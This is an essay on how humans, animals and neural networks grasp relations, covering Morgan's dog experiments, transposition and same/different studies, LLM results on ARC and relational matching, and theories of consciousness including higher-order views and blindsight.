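Morgan's best evidence for his theory was the boy of five or six who can show how he does something but cannot tell anyone how. Developmental psychologists have since studied this gap experimentally. In the 1970s, Annette Karmiloff-Smith and Bärbel Inhelder asked children to balance blocks on a narrow support (*If you want to get ahead, get a theory*). Some blocks were evenly weighted and balanced at the middle, while others were heavier at one end, sometimes because of a hidden weight, and balanced off-centre.

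The youngest children often balanced both kinds of block, by moving the block and feeling which way it tipped. Somewhat older children put every block on the support at its midpoint. When a weighted block fell off, they tended to put it back in the same place, and some decided that it was impossible to balance. Children who were older still took the weight into account and balanced both kinds. The middle group did worse than the youngest because they were following a rule that things balance in the middle. They seem to have apprehended a relation between the support and the length of the block, but the wrong one for the weighted blocks. The youngest children were more like Morgan's terrier, which found the balance point of its stick by trial and error.

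Karmiloff-Smith later proposed a general theory of such changes, which she called *representational redescription*. A child first learns a skill as a procedure, which the child can carry out but not take apart. Reliable success, rather than failure, then leads the mind to re-represent the information in the procedure in a form it can use for other purposes. At first the child may be unable to report this new representation, but later becomes conscious of it and eventually can put it into words. Later work on block balancing and children's drawings has not supported all of the theory's details, but the theory does show how there could be several steps where Morgan described one.

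If there are such steps, a child may apprehend a relation before being able to describe it, so a boy who cannot explain what he is doing may have reached a later step than Morgan thought. Morgan also asked the boy about his own performance, which tests his knowledge of himself as well as his grasp of relations. It would be fairer to ask him how somebody else's knot differs from his own, or to let him point out the difference.

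Redescription does not require introspection in Morgan's sense. It makes new representations from ones already in the child's mind, but it can do this without representing the old ones. If I copy a rough sketch map of a town onto a clean sheet, the new map represents the town, not the sketch. Similarly, a child who has come to think that things balance in the middle is thinking about blocks, and she need not know that she ever had a procedure for balancing them.

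### What a comparison requires

A carpenter who remarks that one shelf is longer than another therefore needs less self-awareness than Morgan supposed. He must think of both shelves together, relying on memory if one is out of sight, and he must attend to their lengths rather than their colours. He can do this without thinking about his own seeing or remembering.

He may not even have to consider length apart from the shelves. Mead (1907), in *Concerning Animal Perception*, discussed L. T. Hobhouse's view that cats, dogs and monkeys apprehend relations in what they perceive but cannot isolate them in thought. Mead doubted that there is a sharp line between perceiving things and reasoning about them, because he thought that perceiving a physical thing already involves taking how it looks as a guide to how it would feel to handle. Yet someone climbing quickly up a cliff seems to be conscious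 only of the surroundings and his own movements. If Mead was right, there may be degrees of apprehending a relation, but a greater degree need not involve more attention to oneself.

The carpenter does need to recognise his own states when he compares them, as when he says that his back hurts less than it did yesterday. He also needs to when he wonders whether he misjudged the shelves because of a bad viewing angle. Some philosophers argue that no creature can believe anything without understanding that beliefs can be false. If they are right, the carpenter needs this understanding to judge that one shelf is longer, but he needs it just as much to judge that the shelf is made of oak. The requirement would come from believing, not from thinking about a relation.

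Morgan doubted that animals apprehend even the associations that guide their lives, because he thought only a reflective mind could apprehend them. Without that assumption, an animal's lack of reflection is no reason to deny that it apprehends relations. Researchers have to test its grasp of relations directly, and an animal that passes may still know nothing about its own mind.

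## What do experiments show about the grasp of relations in animals and neural networks?

Morgan wanted experiments to replace anecdotes about clever animals, and he ran some himself with his fox terrier, Tony. He threw a stick into a field fenced with upright rails about six inches apart, then called the dog back to the path outside. Tony carried the stick by the middle, so its ends caught on the rails. Tony pushed, dropped the stick, came through without it, went back, seized it by the middle again and pulled. The next day he fetched a nine-inch stick a dozen times and learned to get it through by tilting his head, but this did not help him with a longer one. He then found that he could run round by an open fence and soon stopped trying the rails, for which Morgan credited him with "the intelligence to shirk the difficulty which he could not overcome".

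Later Morgan used a stick with a crook at one end, which hooked on a rail. Tony could have freed it by pushing it up, but he tugged at it for half an hour or more, holding it in nearly every possible way, until he happened to seize the crook and break it off. A passer-by who had watched for two minutes remarked that the dog knew where the hitch was. Morgan, who had seen all the failures, concluded that Tony had found the solution by trial and error and had not apprehended how the stick was related to the rails. That conclusion is fair for these sticks and rails, but a dog that cannot grasp this relation might still grasp an easier one.

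Morgan came closer to a modern test when he threw a ball into a right-angled corner. Over four days, Tony learned to take a short cut to the left to meet the ball as it bounced off one side. On the fifth day, Morgan threw it against the other side, so that it bounced to the right. Tony ran left as before and searched for eleven minutes. He never learned to predict the bounce from the direction of the throw. Researchers still use such changes to find out what an animal has learned, because a habit tied to the training situation often fails in a new one.

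Sally, a chimpanzee at the Zoological Gardens in London, had learned to hand her keeper as many straws as he asked for. Morgan watched sixteen trials with numbers up to five, and she was right in eleven. If she had been guessing among five numbers, she would have been right about three times, so she had clearly learned which size of group went with which word. Morgan thought she could do this without any idea of number, because a group of three looks different from a group of four. He gave the same explanation for a rook that reportedly kept away from its nest when two men entered a hut and one left, or three entered and two left, but lost track when five or six went in. He called his view of Sally "merely my own opinion" and allowed that she might be acquiring the rudiments of reflection. The sixteen trials could not settle the matter, because she had practised with all these numbers. Asking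 her for one straw more than the keeper was holding would have been more informative.

### Choosing the larger square without comparing squares

In 1918 the German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler reported that hens seemed to respond to a relation. He trained some to peck grain from the darker of two grey papers, then replaced the lighter paper with one darker than either. A hen that had learned to peck at a particular shade should have stayed with the old paper, but in most tests the hens chose the new one. Psychologists call this *transposition*, by analogy with a tune that keeps its intervals when played in another key.

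The American psychologist Kenneth Spence showed in 1937 how an animal could do this without comparing anything. In his theory, a reward strengthens the animal's tendency to approach the rewarded stimulus and, more weakly, anything similar. An unrewarded choice builds inhibition, which spreads in the same way. The animal approaches the stimulus for which the tendency to approach most exceeds the inhibition.

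Suppose an animal gets food for choosing a square of size 3 and nothing for choosing one of size 2. Suppose also that the reward strength is 10 at size 3 and falls by 2 with each step away in size, and that the inhibition is 7 at size 2 and falls by 3 with each step away, but never below 0.

| Size of square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward strength | 6 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
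| Inhibition | 4 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Net value | 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

The animal picks size 3 over size 2, as it was trained to. It also picks size 4, which it has never seen before, over size 3, so it appears to have learned to choose the larger square. But it chooses the smaller square when offered sizes 5 and 6, or sizes 1 and 2. If Spence was right that each square has its own value regardless of the square beside it, an animal can pass Köhler's test without even sensing a relation, let alone apprehending one.

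In the table, the value is highest at size 4, although size 3 earned the food. Real animals also show this *peak shift*. In 1959 H. M. Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at light of one wavelength but not at a slightly longer one, and the birds then pecked most at a wavelength a little shorter than the rewarded one. According to *Is Generalization General?*, researchers usually take a curve that rises and then falls as a sign that the learner is going by similarity, and one that keeps rising beyond the training examples as a sign of a relational rule. *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* adds that peak shift tends to emerge when something hinders the use of a rule.

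Margaret Kuenne found a related difference among young children in 1946. She trained them to choose the smaller of two squares and then tested them on other pairs. Children of every age chose the smaller square when the new pair was close in size to the old one. When the new pair was much smaller, the youngest chose more or less at random, while most of the oldest still chose the smaller square. Kuenne linked the change to the children's growing use of words for size.

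Spence's theory does not explain every case. In 1954 Douglas Lawrence and Joseph DeRivera trained rats with cards whose lower half was always the same middle grey. The rat had to go one way if the upper half was lighter and the other way if it was darker. They then changed both halves, so that a dark upper half might still be lighter than the half below it. The rats mostly responded to the contrast between the two halves. They were at least sensing a relation, since the shade of the upper half alone would have sent them the wrong way.

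Hens have also passed a harder test than Köhler's. In a six-term series, a hen learns to choose A over B, B over C, and so on down to F, and then has to choose between two items she has never seen together, such as B and E. *Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task* reports that hens could choose correctly, and that for all but one hen the results did not seem to depend on how often each item had earned a reward. This makes a purely associative explanation harder to defend, but a hen could keep six items in order without considering the order itself.

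### Same and different

Sameness is the relation that experimenters have tested most often in animals. In the usual task, an animal sees a sample picture between two others and has to choose the one that matches the sample. If the task uses only two pictures, A and B, there are only four possible arrangements. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* explains that a pigeon could then get every trial right without any concept of sameness, by learning to peck left when it sees AAB or BBA and right when it sees ABB or BAA.

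An animal that has only memorised particular arrangements of pictures cannot use them to judge new ones. Jeffrey Katz and Anthony Wright trained pigeons to peck a second photograph if it matched the first and a white square if it did not. The birds failed to transfer the task to new photographs after training with only eight, but *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* reports that they did very well with new ones after training with a large number. Black-capped chickadees had more limited success with sounds. In *Auditory Same/Different Concept Learning and Generalization in Black-Capped Chickadees (Poecile atricapillus)*, Hoeschele, Cook and colleagues (2012) found that the birds could tell sequences of identical notes from sequences of different ones, even when the notes were new, but did much less well with notes outside the range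 of pitches they had trained on.

An animal may also solve these tasks by noticing how varied a display looks. Edward Wasserman, Michael Young and their colleagues trained pigeons with arrays of sixteen small pictures that were either all alike or all different. They measured variety by *entropy*, a quantity from information theory:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the display's pictures that are of kind i. Sixteen identical pictures have an entropy of 0, two different pictures have an entropy of 1, and sixteen different pictures have an entropy of 4. A pigeon that judges by variety should therefore tend to treat two different pictures as "same", because 1 is closer to 0 than to 4. The pigeons' accuracy did fall sharply when the experimenters used fewer pictures, whereas anyone who apprehends difference as a relation should find two pictures at least as easy as sixteen.

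### Matching one relation to another

*Relational matching-to-sample* is more demanding. The animal sees a pair such as AA and has to choose between BB and CD. Neither choice shares an item with the sample, so the only basis for matching AA with BB is that both are pairs of identical things. Morgan illustrated this kind of comparison with his printed points.

In 1983 the American psychologist David Premack reported that chimpanzees passed this test only if they had been through his language training, in which plastic tokens stood for words. His best pupil, Sarah, could also complete analogies between household objects, such as matching a key and a lock with a can opener and a can. In 1997 Roger Thompson, David Oden and Sarah Boysen showed that language training was not necessary. They tested three chimpanzees that had no such training but had used tokens for numbers and for other conditional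 choices. These chimpanzees matched relations as well as Premack's Sarah did, from the beginning. The experimenters rewarded every choice, right or wrong, so the chimpanzees could not have learned the answers during the test.

Thompson and his colleagues concluded that what mattered was experience with a token that always stood for the same relation. If a heart-shaped token means "same", a chimpanzee can think of the heart when it sees AA and again when it sees BB, and then match the pairs by comparing two signs instead of two relations. H. B. Medlicott, a geologist whom Morgan quoted with approval, had proposed something similar for human evolution. He thought language gave the brain a "material notation" for relations that the senses could not record.

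But tokens are not essential. In 2011 Joël Fagot and Roger Thompson reported that six of 29 baboons had learned relational matching on computer screens, after many thousands of trials, and that five of the six could then match new items. In the same year, Truppa, Piano Mortari and colleagues trained five capuchins with displays containing various numbers of items and found the first evidence of this ability in a monkey from the Americas (*Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks*). The baboon results can support either side, because most of the baboons never learned a task that human adults understand at once, but the few that did show that a baboon's brain can do it.

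Two hooded crows did better with less training. Anna Smirnova and her colleagues (2015) taught them only to match items that were the same in colour, shape or number. They then mixed in relational trials, on which they rewarded the crows whatever they chose. The crows chose the matching relation about three-quarters of the time without having been trained to do so.

Antone Martinho and Alex Kacelnik (2016) tested newly hatched ducklings without using rewards. Ducklings learn to follow the first moving things they see, so the experimenters showed each one a moving pair of objects that were either alike or different in shape or colour. When the ducklings could then follow either of two new pairs, about two-thirds preferred the pair with the same relation as the first. This is impressive for such young animals, but each duckling had to recognise only one relation in new objects, and it could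 have done so by preferring a pair that looked about as varied as the first.

### Do only human beings reinterpret relations?

In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli applied the same objection to relational matching. An animal could match AA with BB rather than CD by comparing the amount of variety in each pair, which is low in AA and BB and high in CD. They concluded that animals are good at picking up relations they can perceive, but that only humans reinterpret these relations as structures with roles that different things can fill. They called this the *relational reinterpretation hypothesis*. For example, someone who understands that Anna is taller than Ben keeps track of who is the taller and who is the shorter, and can see at once that if Ben were taller than Carl, Anna would be too. The hypothesis is close to Morgan's view of animals, but Penn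 and his colleagues attributed the difference between humans and animals to how the mind represents roles, whereas Morgan attributed it to reflection.

Their objection shows that success at matching AA with BB does not prove that crows and chimpanzees grasp sameness, though it does not show that they were using variety either. With only two items, "no variety" and "the same" pick out the same displays, so experimenters cannot use such pairs to tell the two explanations apart. They would need relations that differ while the variety stays the same, such as the sequences ABA and ABB, which both contain two items of one kind and one of another and differ only in order.

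The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez asked in a reply whether the hypothesis explains the gap between human beings and animals or only redescribes it. In another reply, Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie emphasised relational language, which seems to help children and apes compare relations. If they are right, part of the gap comes from the words and symbols that people acquire, and a human being without any might be much worse at comparing relations. The results from Thompson's chimpanzees and Kuenne's children fit this view, though neither experiment shows that symbols account for the whole gap.

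More recent results have not settled the dispute. Reboul, Claidière and colleagues (2025), in *Testing semantic compositionality in baboons (Papio papio) through relearning and generalization*, trained baboons to match pictures by shape when they saw one symbol and by colour when they saw another. In three experiments, the baboons gave no sign of applying these rules to combinations they had not memorised. In a fourth, they relearned the task better when the rules stayed the same, so they may have retained something more general than the trained combinations. Insufficient training is one possible explanation for the failures in the first three experiments.

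Crows noticed geometric regularities that baboons had missed, such as parallel sides, symmetry and equal angles. *Crows recognize geometric regularity* warns against reading too much into this contrast. The crows had to stay at 75% correct for five sessions in a row before moving on, while the baboons had to reach 80% only once, and the odd shapes were easier to spot in the crows' test. An animal can fail a relational test because of its training or the pictures used, not only because it can't grasp the relation.

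### How well do neural networks handle abstract relations?

For years neural networks recognised objects well but did badly with abstract relations. That is no longer true on the best-known test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each ARC puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The best program in the 2024 competition solved about 54% of the hidden puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*.

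ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without stated rules or goals. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with a special test setup. The system described in Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 with an open model running offline on modest hardware. Several copies of the model write small programs that turn the input grid into the output grid, and test them on the examples. A program that works on a new grid is an explicit statement of how the input and output grids are related.

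Smaller open models still have uneven abilities. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) made 1,600 new puzzles, each built around one of sixteen concepts. The best models they tested solved about 83% of the test grids for "Center" but only 44% for "Same / Different". These puzzles are much harder than choosing between BB and CD, so the low score does not show that the models are worse than pigeons at recognizing sameness. The models were also inconsistent. Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest overall, solved at least one of ten test grids on 93% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23%. Someone who had fully grasped a puzzle's rule should rarely solve some of its grids and fail others.

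Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Object or Relation?*, gave a version of the animal test to models that process both pictures and text. Each model saw two sample pictures that shared a made-up name, such as a row of circles sized small, large, small and a row of triangles in the same pattern. It then had to choose which of two other pictures had that name. One repeated the pattern with new objects, and the other reused the old objects in a different pattern. Each model did 729 trials, with the two answers shown in both orders.

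| Model | Chose the same relation when answering directly | Chose it when told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% |

Since the name was made up, neither answer was strictly wrong, and the scores measure whether a model matches pictures by their objects or by the relation between them. Young children and apes also tend to match by objects. Haiku's rise from 43% to 100% suggests that it could already find the relation but did not use it in a quick answer. Adding more objects to each picture made several of the weaker models more likely to match by the relation, much as larger displays helped pigeons. Even GPT-5.4 scored only 82.5% when the relation was equality of number.

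### Do networks represent a relation apart from the things related?

Researchers can examine the inner workings of a neural network much more easily than those of a crow's brain. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied the language model Llama3-70B. They gave it two examples of an ABA or ABB pattern and the first two words of a third. The model completed 95% of the patterns correctly. It could not rely on having seen the words together, because they were arbitrary, or on how varied the words were, because ABA and ABB are equally varied.

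To see how the model did this, the researchers compared sequences like "lamp frog lamp" and "frog lamp lamp". Both end in "lamp", but the last word repeats the first word in one and the middle word in the other. They ran the model on both sequences and copied the activity of selected parts from one run into the other. Copying the activity of certain *attention heads*, which carry information from one position in a text to another, pushed the model towards the answer that the other pattern required. These heads encoded a word's role in the pattern, A or B, rather than the word itself. Later heads used these roles to predict the next role, and others then retrieved the word that filled it.

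Hobhouse thought animals could not distinguish a relation from its terms, and Morgan replied that making this distinction was just what he meant by perceiving a relation. The experimenters could change the role in Llama3-70B without changing the words, so the model separates the relation from its terms, at least for this relation.

But success at the task does not guarantee such a code. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to complete ABA and ABB patterns. They then replaced a network's internal code for one role with its code for the other and counted how often its answer switched to the one the other rule would give. A high rate means the network relies on a code for the role itself.

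| What the researchers varied | Answers that switched with little variety in training | Answers that switched with more variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | About 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 |
| Share of words that always had the same role | About 0% when all did | 98% when none did |
| Size of vocabulary | 5% with 100 words | Nearly 100% with 500 words |
| Number of rules, with a vocabulary of 100 words | 5% with two rules | 95% with ten rules |

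When every word always had the same role, the networks still completed familiar patterns almost perfectly, because they could learn which words were As and which were Bs. Li and Webb then reversed the words' roles. Networks with a small vocabulary failed, but those with a larger one coped. Some of the networks that began without a role code developed one when training continued long after they had mastered the task. Even simple networks without attention heads developed such codes, so the variety of the training mattered more than the design.

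This result matters for the animal experiments too, because two learners can have the same score on familiar material while only one of them represents the relation. Katz and Wright's pigeons, like the networks, did better with new pictures after training on many old ones. Experimenters could also give animals the reversed-role test, in which some pictures appear only in matching pairs during training and only in mismatched pairs afterwards.

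Researchers have found related structures in models that process pictures. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) extracted internal codes for visual relations from such a model, changed the model's behaviour by manipulating them, and used them on analogies involving relations outside the training set. Mondorf and colleagues found that models group puzzles internally more by what happens to the objects, such as moving or recolouring, than by concepts such as "inside" and "outside". They had not yet tested whether the models use this grouping to solve the puzzles, so their finding is weaker evidence than the experiments in which changing a code changes the answer.

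A system can have a separate code for a relation without fully apprehending it. In the sense used here, apprehending a relation also requires being able to use that code for other tasks, such as comparing the relation with a different one or describing it. Li and Webb's smallest networks had a separate code but could only complete patterns.

### What does describing a relation prove?

Morgan thought it would be "conclusive evidence" that animals apprehend relations if they described things to one another. A dog may lead a friend to its enemy by behaving in ways that make the friend follow. But to tell another dog where to grip a stick, it would need signs for relations such as "near" and "end", and Morgan thought nobody could use such signs without having picked out the relations. As Fitzpatrick and Goodrich explain, he had earlier argued that language makes a science of human minds possible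 because people can use it to check their guesses about one another.

Language models describe relations fluently, but they learned to do so from the many descriptions people have written. A model might tell someone to hold a heavy-knobbed stick near the knob because similar advice was in its training data. Morgan's criterion works for dogs partly because a dog has no descriptions to copy. When a language model gives a familiar description of a familiar thing, that is very weak evidence that it grasps the relation.

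A model's description could still count as evidence that it grasps a relation. Children also learn words like "taller" from other people, and we still take a child to understand the word if she can apply it correctly to two strangers. It matters whether the speaker can correctly describe an arrangement that nobody has described before, and whether the description is connected with what the speaker does.

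In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this. They gave 480 grid puzzles to three models that were then among the strongest, and asked for the answer and the rule behind it. In more than 90% of the cases they checked, the answer followed from the stated rule, even when both were wrong. The stated rules were therefore related to how the models reached their answers.

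The models often gave rules other than the ones the puzzle designers intended. About 27% of the correct answers from OpenAI's o3 came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, the solver had to pick out the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead listed the rarest colour codes in numerical order and took the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. Beger and colleagues reasonably count this against the claim that the models think about the puzzles as people do. But being the second smallest of several numbers is also a relation, so by Morgan's criterion Claude had described a relation, though not the one that people notice.

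When the models had to work from pictures instead of numbers, they were better at stating rules than at following them. The model o3 stated the intended rule on 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid on only 29%. Morgan's boy of five or six, by contrast, could perform a task but could not describe it. Either ability can therefore fail without the other, so a test of only one may underestimate what a system has grasped.

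Words can also give a model a second way to identify a relation. Minegishi and colleagues switched off the three attention heads that contributed most to relational answers in the model Gemma-4-26B. Its direct answers fell to chance, but when it reasoned in words first, it again chose the relational answer every time. Tokens may have similarly helped Premack's and Thompson's chimpanzees by giving them something to match other than the relation itself. This fits Medlicott's idea of language as a notation. It also means we can't tell from a model's success with words which relations it picks up without them.

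Morgan also suggested how to tell description from mere leading. Suppose a bullied small dog runs to a big friend and gets it to follow, and an experimenter then takes the small dog away. If the big dog goes on alone and thrashes the right enemy, the small one has probably told it something. Language models could be given a similar test, in which one model studies a newly made puzzle and writes down the rule, and another tries to solve the puzzle from that rule without seeing the examples. If this worked on many new puzzles, the first model must have put the relation into words, wherever it had learned the words.

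## Can a creature feel without knowing that it feels?

A carpenter can judge which of two shelves is longer without thinking about his mind. It is harder to say whether he could have a sore back without knowing it, because a pain that nobody notices hardly sounds like a pain. In *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a reply to John Locke written around 1704, the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argued that our minds are full of perceptions we do not notice. People who live beside a mill or a waterfall soon stop attending to its noise, although it still affects them. Leibniz also reasoned that "a hundred thousand nothings can't make something", so someone on the shore who hears the sea roar must be hearing each wave a little.

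The roar of the sea shows that each wave affects the ear, but the ear might add the waves together before the mind perceives anything. A kitchen scale that cannot register one grain of rice can still weigh a cupful. Leibniz's better example is a noise we notice only when somebody mentions it a moment later. We then remember hearing it, so he concluded that we had heard it without being aware of it at the time.

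Leibniz called representing things *perception* and coined *apperception* for awareness of it. In the *Monadology* (1714), he complained that Descartes's followers had ignored perceptions without awareness and had therefore denied that animals have souls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind* quotes his definition of apperception as "consciousness, or the reflective knowledge of this internal state". Scholars disagree about whether he allowed it to animals. On the usual reading only rational minds have it, but in one passage a wild boar barely perceives a man until the man shouts, then apperceives him and charges. The boar becomes aware of the man, though, not of its own seeing. Leibniz's definition treats consciousness and knowledge of one's own state as the same, and the boar may have the first without the second. According to the Internet Encyclopedia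 of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz*, he certainly thought that animals have feelings.

### What makes a feeling conscious?

When philosophers ask whether a feeling is conscious, they usually mean whether there is something it is like to have that feeling, in Thomas Nagel's phrase. They call this *phenomenal consciousness*, and they disagree about whether it requires the subject to represent its own state.

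| Theory | What makes a state conscious | What it implies about a newborn in pain |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-order (David Rosenthal) | The subject represents itself as being in the state. | The pain is conscious only if the baby can represent itself as having it. |
| First-order (Fred Dretske) | The state represents the body or the world in a way that can guide belief and action. | The pain can be conscious although the baby has no thoughts about itself. |
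| Self-intimating (Franz Brentano, Jean-Paul Sartre, Dan Zahavi) | The state includes an implicit awareness of itself. | The baby is implicitly aware of its pain but need not recognise it. |

Rosenthal begins with mental states that are not conscious. A woman may be angry with her brother all afternoon and realise it only when a friend remarks on how she has been talking. While she was in no way aware of her anger, nobody would have called it conscious. Rosenthal infers that a state is conscious when the subject is aware of being in it, and he thinks this awareness is a thought that one is in that state.

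If the higher-order thought that makes a feeling conscious also had to be conscious, it would need another thought about it, and so on without end. Leibniz noticed that a mind that reflected on every thought would never get on to a new one. Rosenthal avoids the regress by holding that the higher-order thought is usually unconscious. This also gives him an answer to Peter Carruthers, who objected in *Brute Experience* (1989) that someone who consciously sees a dagger on a desk is attending to the dagger and not to himself. He would not notice an unconscious thought about himself. So even on Rosenthal's theory, a person can feel a pain without being able to report any thought about it.

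Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory has trouble with mistaken higher-order thoughts. Suppose someone has the higher-order thought that she is in pain when there is no pain. Rosenthal accepts that it would seem to her exactly as if she were in pain. Critics reply that the pain itself then contributes nothing to how she feels, which is hard to believe.

Carruthers (2004), in *Suffering without Subjectivity*, summarises the first-order theorists' view that a perception is conscious when its content is available for forming beliefs and making decisions. In his best argument, Dretske imagines a woman looking carefully at two arrays of spots that are identical except that one has an extra spot. She sees every spot in both arrays but does not notice that they differ. Her two experiences therefore differ, because only one includes the extra spot, but she is unaware of that difference. Dretske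 concluded that an experience is conscious because it makes us aware of something else, and that we need not be aware of the experience itself.

The woman failed to apprehend a relation between the arrays. A higher-order theorist can say that she was aware of each experience as she had it but never compared them, just as she could know two people well without realising that one is taller. Dretske's case therefore refutes only the claim that we are aware of every difference between our conscious experiences. It doesn't settle whether we must be aware of each experience in some way.

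In 1874, Brentano argued that when we hear a tone, the hearing is directed mainly at the tone and incidentally at itself. We are therefore aware of the hearing without needing a second mental act, which avoids an endless regress of further acts. Sartre gave the example of a man counting cigarettes. If someone asks what he is doing, he answers at once that he is counting, although until then he had been thinking only about the cigarettes. Sartre thought he could answer so readily because he had been implicitly aware of counting all along. Zahavi, a contemporary Danish philosopher, has developed this view and stresses that this implicit awareness does not involve observing the experience as an object.

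In Leibniz's example of the unnoticed noise, as in Sartre's example, a question leads someone to report what was happening a moment before. Sartre explained the report by an awareness that was already there, while Leibniz thought the person was remembering a perception that had occurred without awareness. A prompt answer fits both explanations, so Sartre's example does not establish that every experience includes awareness of itself.

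### The objection from infants and animals

Many philosophers reject higher-order theories because these theories seem to imply that babies and most animals feel nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* lists this objection among the standard criticisms. A newborn probably cannot think that it is in pain, and researchers still dispute whether even chimpanzees can think about mental states.

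Some higher-order theorists accept the implication and try to explain why it seems absurd. We work out what a cat is feeling by imagining its point of view. Carruthers pointed out in *Sympathy and subjectivity* (1999) that whatever we imagine this way will be a conscious experience, because we don't know how to imagine an unconscious one. We would therefore credit the cat with conscious experience whether or not it had any. This weakens the evidence from imagination, but people also have other reasons for thinking that a cat feels pain, such as the similarity of its nerves and behaviour to ours.

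Rosenthal prefers to say that higher-order thoughts can be very simple. An animal would not need a theory of minds or a rich concept of itself to think that it is in pain. It might need only to distinguish itself from other things and roughly identify its state. William Lycan compares the higher-order representation to a perception rather than a thought, and says an inner monitor produces it. The psychologist Hakwan Lau has proposed a mechanism, which a mouse might well have, that automatically classifies activity in the brain's sensory areas as a reliable sign of the world or as noise.

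These replies make higher-order theories more plausible but weaken the theories' implications for self-knowledge. An inner monitor could mark a signal as reliable without the mouse recognising that it sees something. If such a monitor is enough for consciousness, a creature can have conscious feelings without reflectively recognising them, and higher-order theorists no longer disagree with Dretske about that.

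### Readers who stop reading

Carruthers described a driver who steers around a double-parked lorry while daydreaming. The driver must have seen the lorry, or he would have hit it, but he was not aware of seeing it and cannot remember it. Carruthers took this to be an unconscious experience. Dretske could say instead that the driver saw the lorry consciously, paid it little attention and forgot it immediately. The driver cannot settle the disagreement because he does not remember seeing the lorry.

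He does remember the daydream. He was conscious of the holiday throughout, though he may not have realised that he had stopped thinking about the road. The psychologist Jonathan Schooler calls the experience itself *experiential consciousness*, and the intermittent noticing of what one is thinking about *meta-awareness*. People often have the first without the second when they read. Sayette, Reichle and Schooler (2009), in *Lost in the Sauce*, tested whether alcohol would affect the two differently.

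The researchers recruited 54 male social drinkers aged 21 to 35. Half drank vodka and cranberry juice containing 0.82 grams of alcohol per kilogram of body weight. The others drank flat tonic water and juice from a glass smeared with vodka. The researchers told everyone that a breath test showed alcohol in their blood. Each man then had half an hour to read up to 34 pages of *War and Peace* on a screen. He pressed a key whenever he caught himself "zoning out", which the researchers described as realising that he had no idea what he had just read and had been thinking about something else. Every two to four minutes, a tone also sounded and the computer asked whether he was zoning out. The researchers excluded four men who had understood very little of the text.

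| | Placebo group | Alcohol group |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that caught the reader zoning out | 12% | 25% |
| Average number of times a reader caught himself | 1.48 | 1.24 |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 70% | 61% |

The drinkers were zoning out about twice as often as the other men when prompted, but they caught themselves no more often. Sayette and his colleagues reasoned that if the drinkers' minds wandered 2.09 times as much and they were equally good at noticing, they should have caught themselves about 3.09 times. They did so only 1.24 times, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < .007). The researchers concluded that alcohol makes the mind wander more and makes people worse at noticing it.

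The figures also fit a simpler explanation. The drinkers may have drifted off no more readily than the sober men, but taken longer to notice each lapse. Suppose a reader who is paying attention is equally likely to drift off at any moment, and each lapse ends when he notices it. The sober men were attending about 88% of the time and the drinkers about 75%, so the drinkers should have caught themselves roughly 1.48 × 0.75 ÷ 0.88 = 1.26 times, which almost exactly matches the result. With 25 men in each group, the experiment cannot show which explanation is right, but both imply that the drinkers were worse at noticing their lapses, which is all that Schooler's distinction requires.

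Rosenthal could accept all this. A man thinking about lunch may have had an unconscious thought that he was doing so, and lacked only the thought that he had stopped reading. The experiment therefore does not refute higher-order theories, but it does show that people can have vivid experiences without taking note of them in a way that lets them change what they are doing. All these men could take note of their experiences, however, and did so as soon as the computer prompted them. The experiment leaves open whether a creature that could never take note of such experiences would still have them.

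### Blindsight

People with blindsight seem to be in the reverse condition, because they pick up visual information but deny seeing anything. Damage to the striate cortex, the main visual area at the back of the brain, can leave a person blind in part of the visual field. Carruthers reported in 1989 that when these patients are asked to guess, they are remarkably good at telling which way a line slopes or where a light is coming from. In tests by the psychologist A. J. Marcel, they reached for objects in the blind area with 80% to 90% of normal accuracy. The usual explanation is that some information travels from the eye to the midbrain without passing through the striate cortex.

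If blindsight patients are right that they see nothing, skilled behaviour is poor evidence of conscious experience, in animals as well as people. But some researchers doubt the patients' denials. In 1983 John Campion, Richard Latto and Y. M. Smith suggested that light might be scattering onto the healthy part of the visual field, or that patches of striate cortex might have survived. They also suggested that patients might have weak conscious vision and hesitate to call it seeing. Some patients do report a feeling that something is there. The philosopher Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that blindsight is degraded conscious vision, which patients underreport because they are cautious.

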